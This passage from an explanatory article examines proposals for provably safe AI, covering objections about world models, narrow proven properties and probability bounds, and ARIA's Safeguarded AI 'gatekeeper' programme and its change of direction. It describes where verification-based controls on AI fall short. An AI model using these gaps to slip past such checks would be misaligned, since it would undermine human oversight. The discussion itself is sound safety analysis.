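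The essay also questions whether anyone can build the necessary world models. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A prediction would also need precise data about the body's starting state, and a project at Google took years to map a millionth of a human brain. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection about biology. The speaker welcomes formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

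A reader replied that the problem in the essay is much harder than the one in the proposals. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body. The reply is fair, and it narrows the claim much as replacing "the patient is safe" with "the concentration stays below C_safe" does. But a narrower property is easier to prove because it leaves more out, and a proof about a list of known pathogens doesn't cover a new one.

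The two sides also disagree about what counts as a guarantee. The essay treats probabilities as estimates, much less valuable than proofs, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues accept a sound limit on the probability of harm. Such a limit would answer part of the essay's objection, but it is only as reliable as the world model used to derive it.

When a model is uncertain, the standard approach is to overestimate what could happen. In the cruise-control example, this already required stronger braking than ordinary brakes can provide. A model of human behaviour would be much less certain than a model of a car. If it had to include everything people might do, the verifier might have to reject every useful action.

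### What has happened since 2024

The largest test of the idea has been a programme led by Dalrymple at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) describes a £59 million programme that aims to build "gatekeeper" AI, which uses world models and proofs to limit the risks from other AI systems.

ARIA stopped selecting teams for the second phase of the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. In November 2025, it explained that the programme's leaders expected frontier AI to provide many of the needed capabilities by default, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than before (ARIA, 2025). The programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, now describes a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. The core mission of building mathematical tools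 for assurance has not changed.

ARIA gave a different reason, so the decision is not evidence that the critics were right. But the critics' objections are weakest for the new applications. Programs and chip designs are already formal objects, so a proof about them depends much less on a model of people or biology.

Recent work supports ARIA's expectation that AI will make proofs easier to produce. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop his theory and write the Rocq proofs. He checked the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements himself, because Rocq can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem expresses the intended claim.

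There has been less progress on world models. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also worked on the braking study. The world model in that study only has to reproduce what a low-resolution camera sees as a car approaches a stationary obstacle, but even this model is still only assumed to match the real camera.
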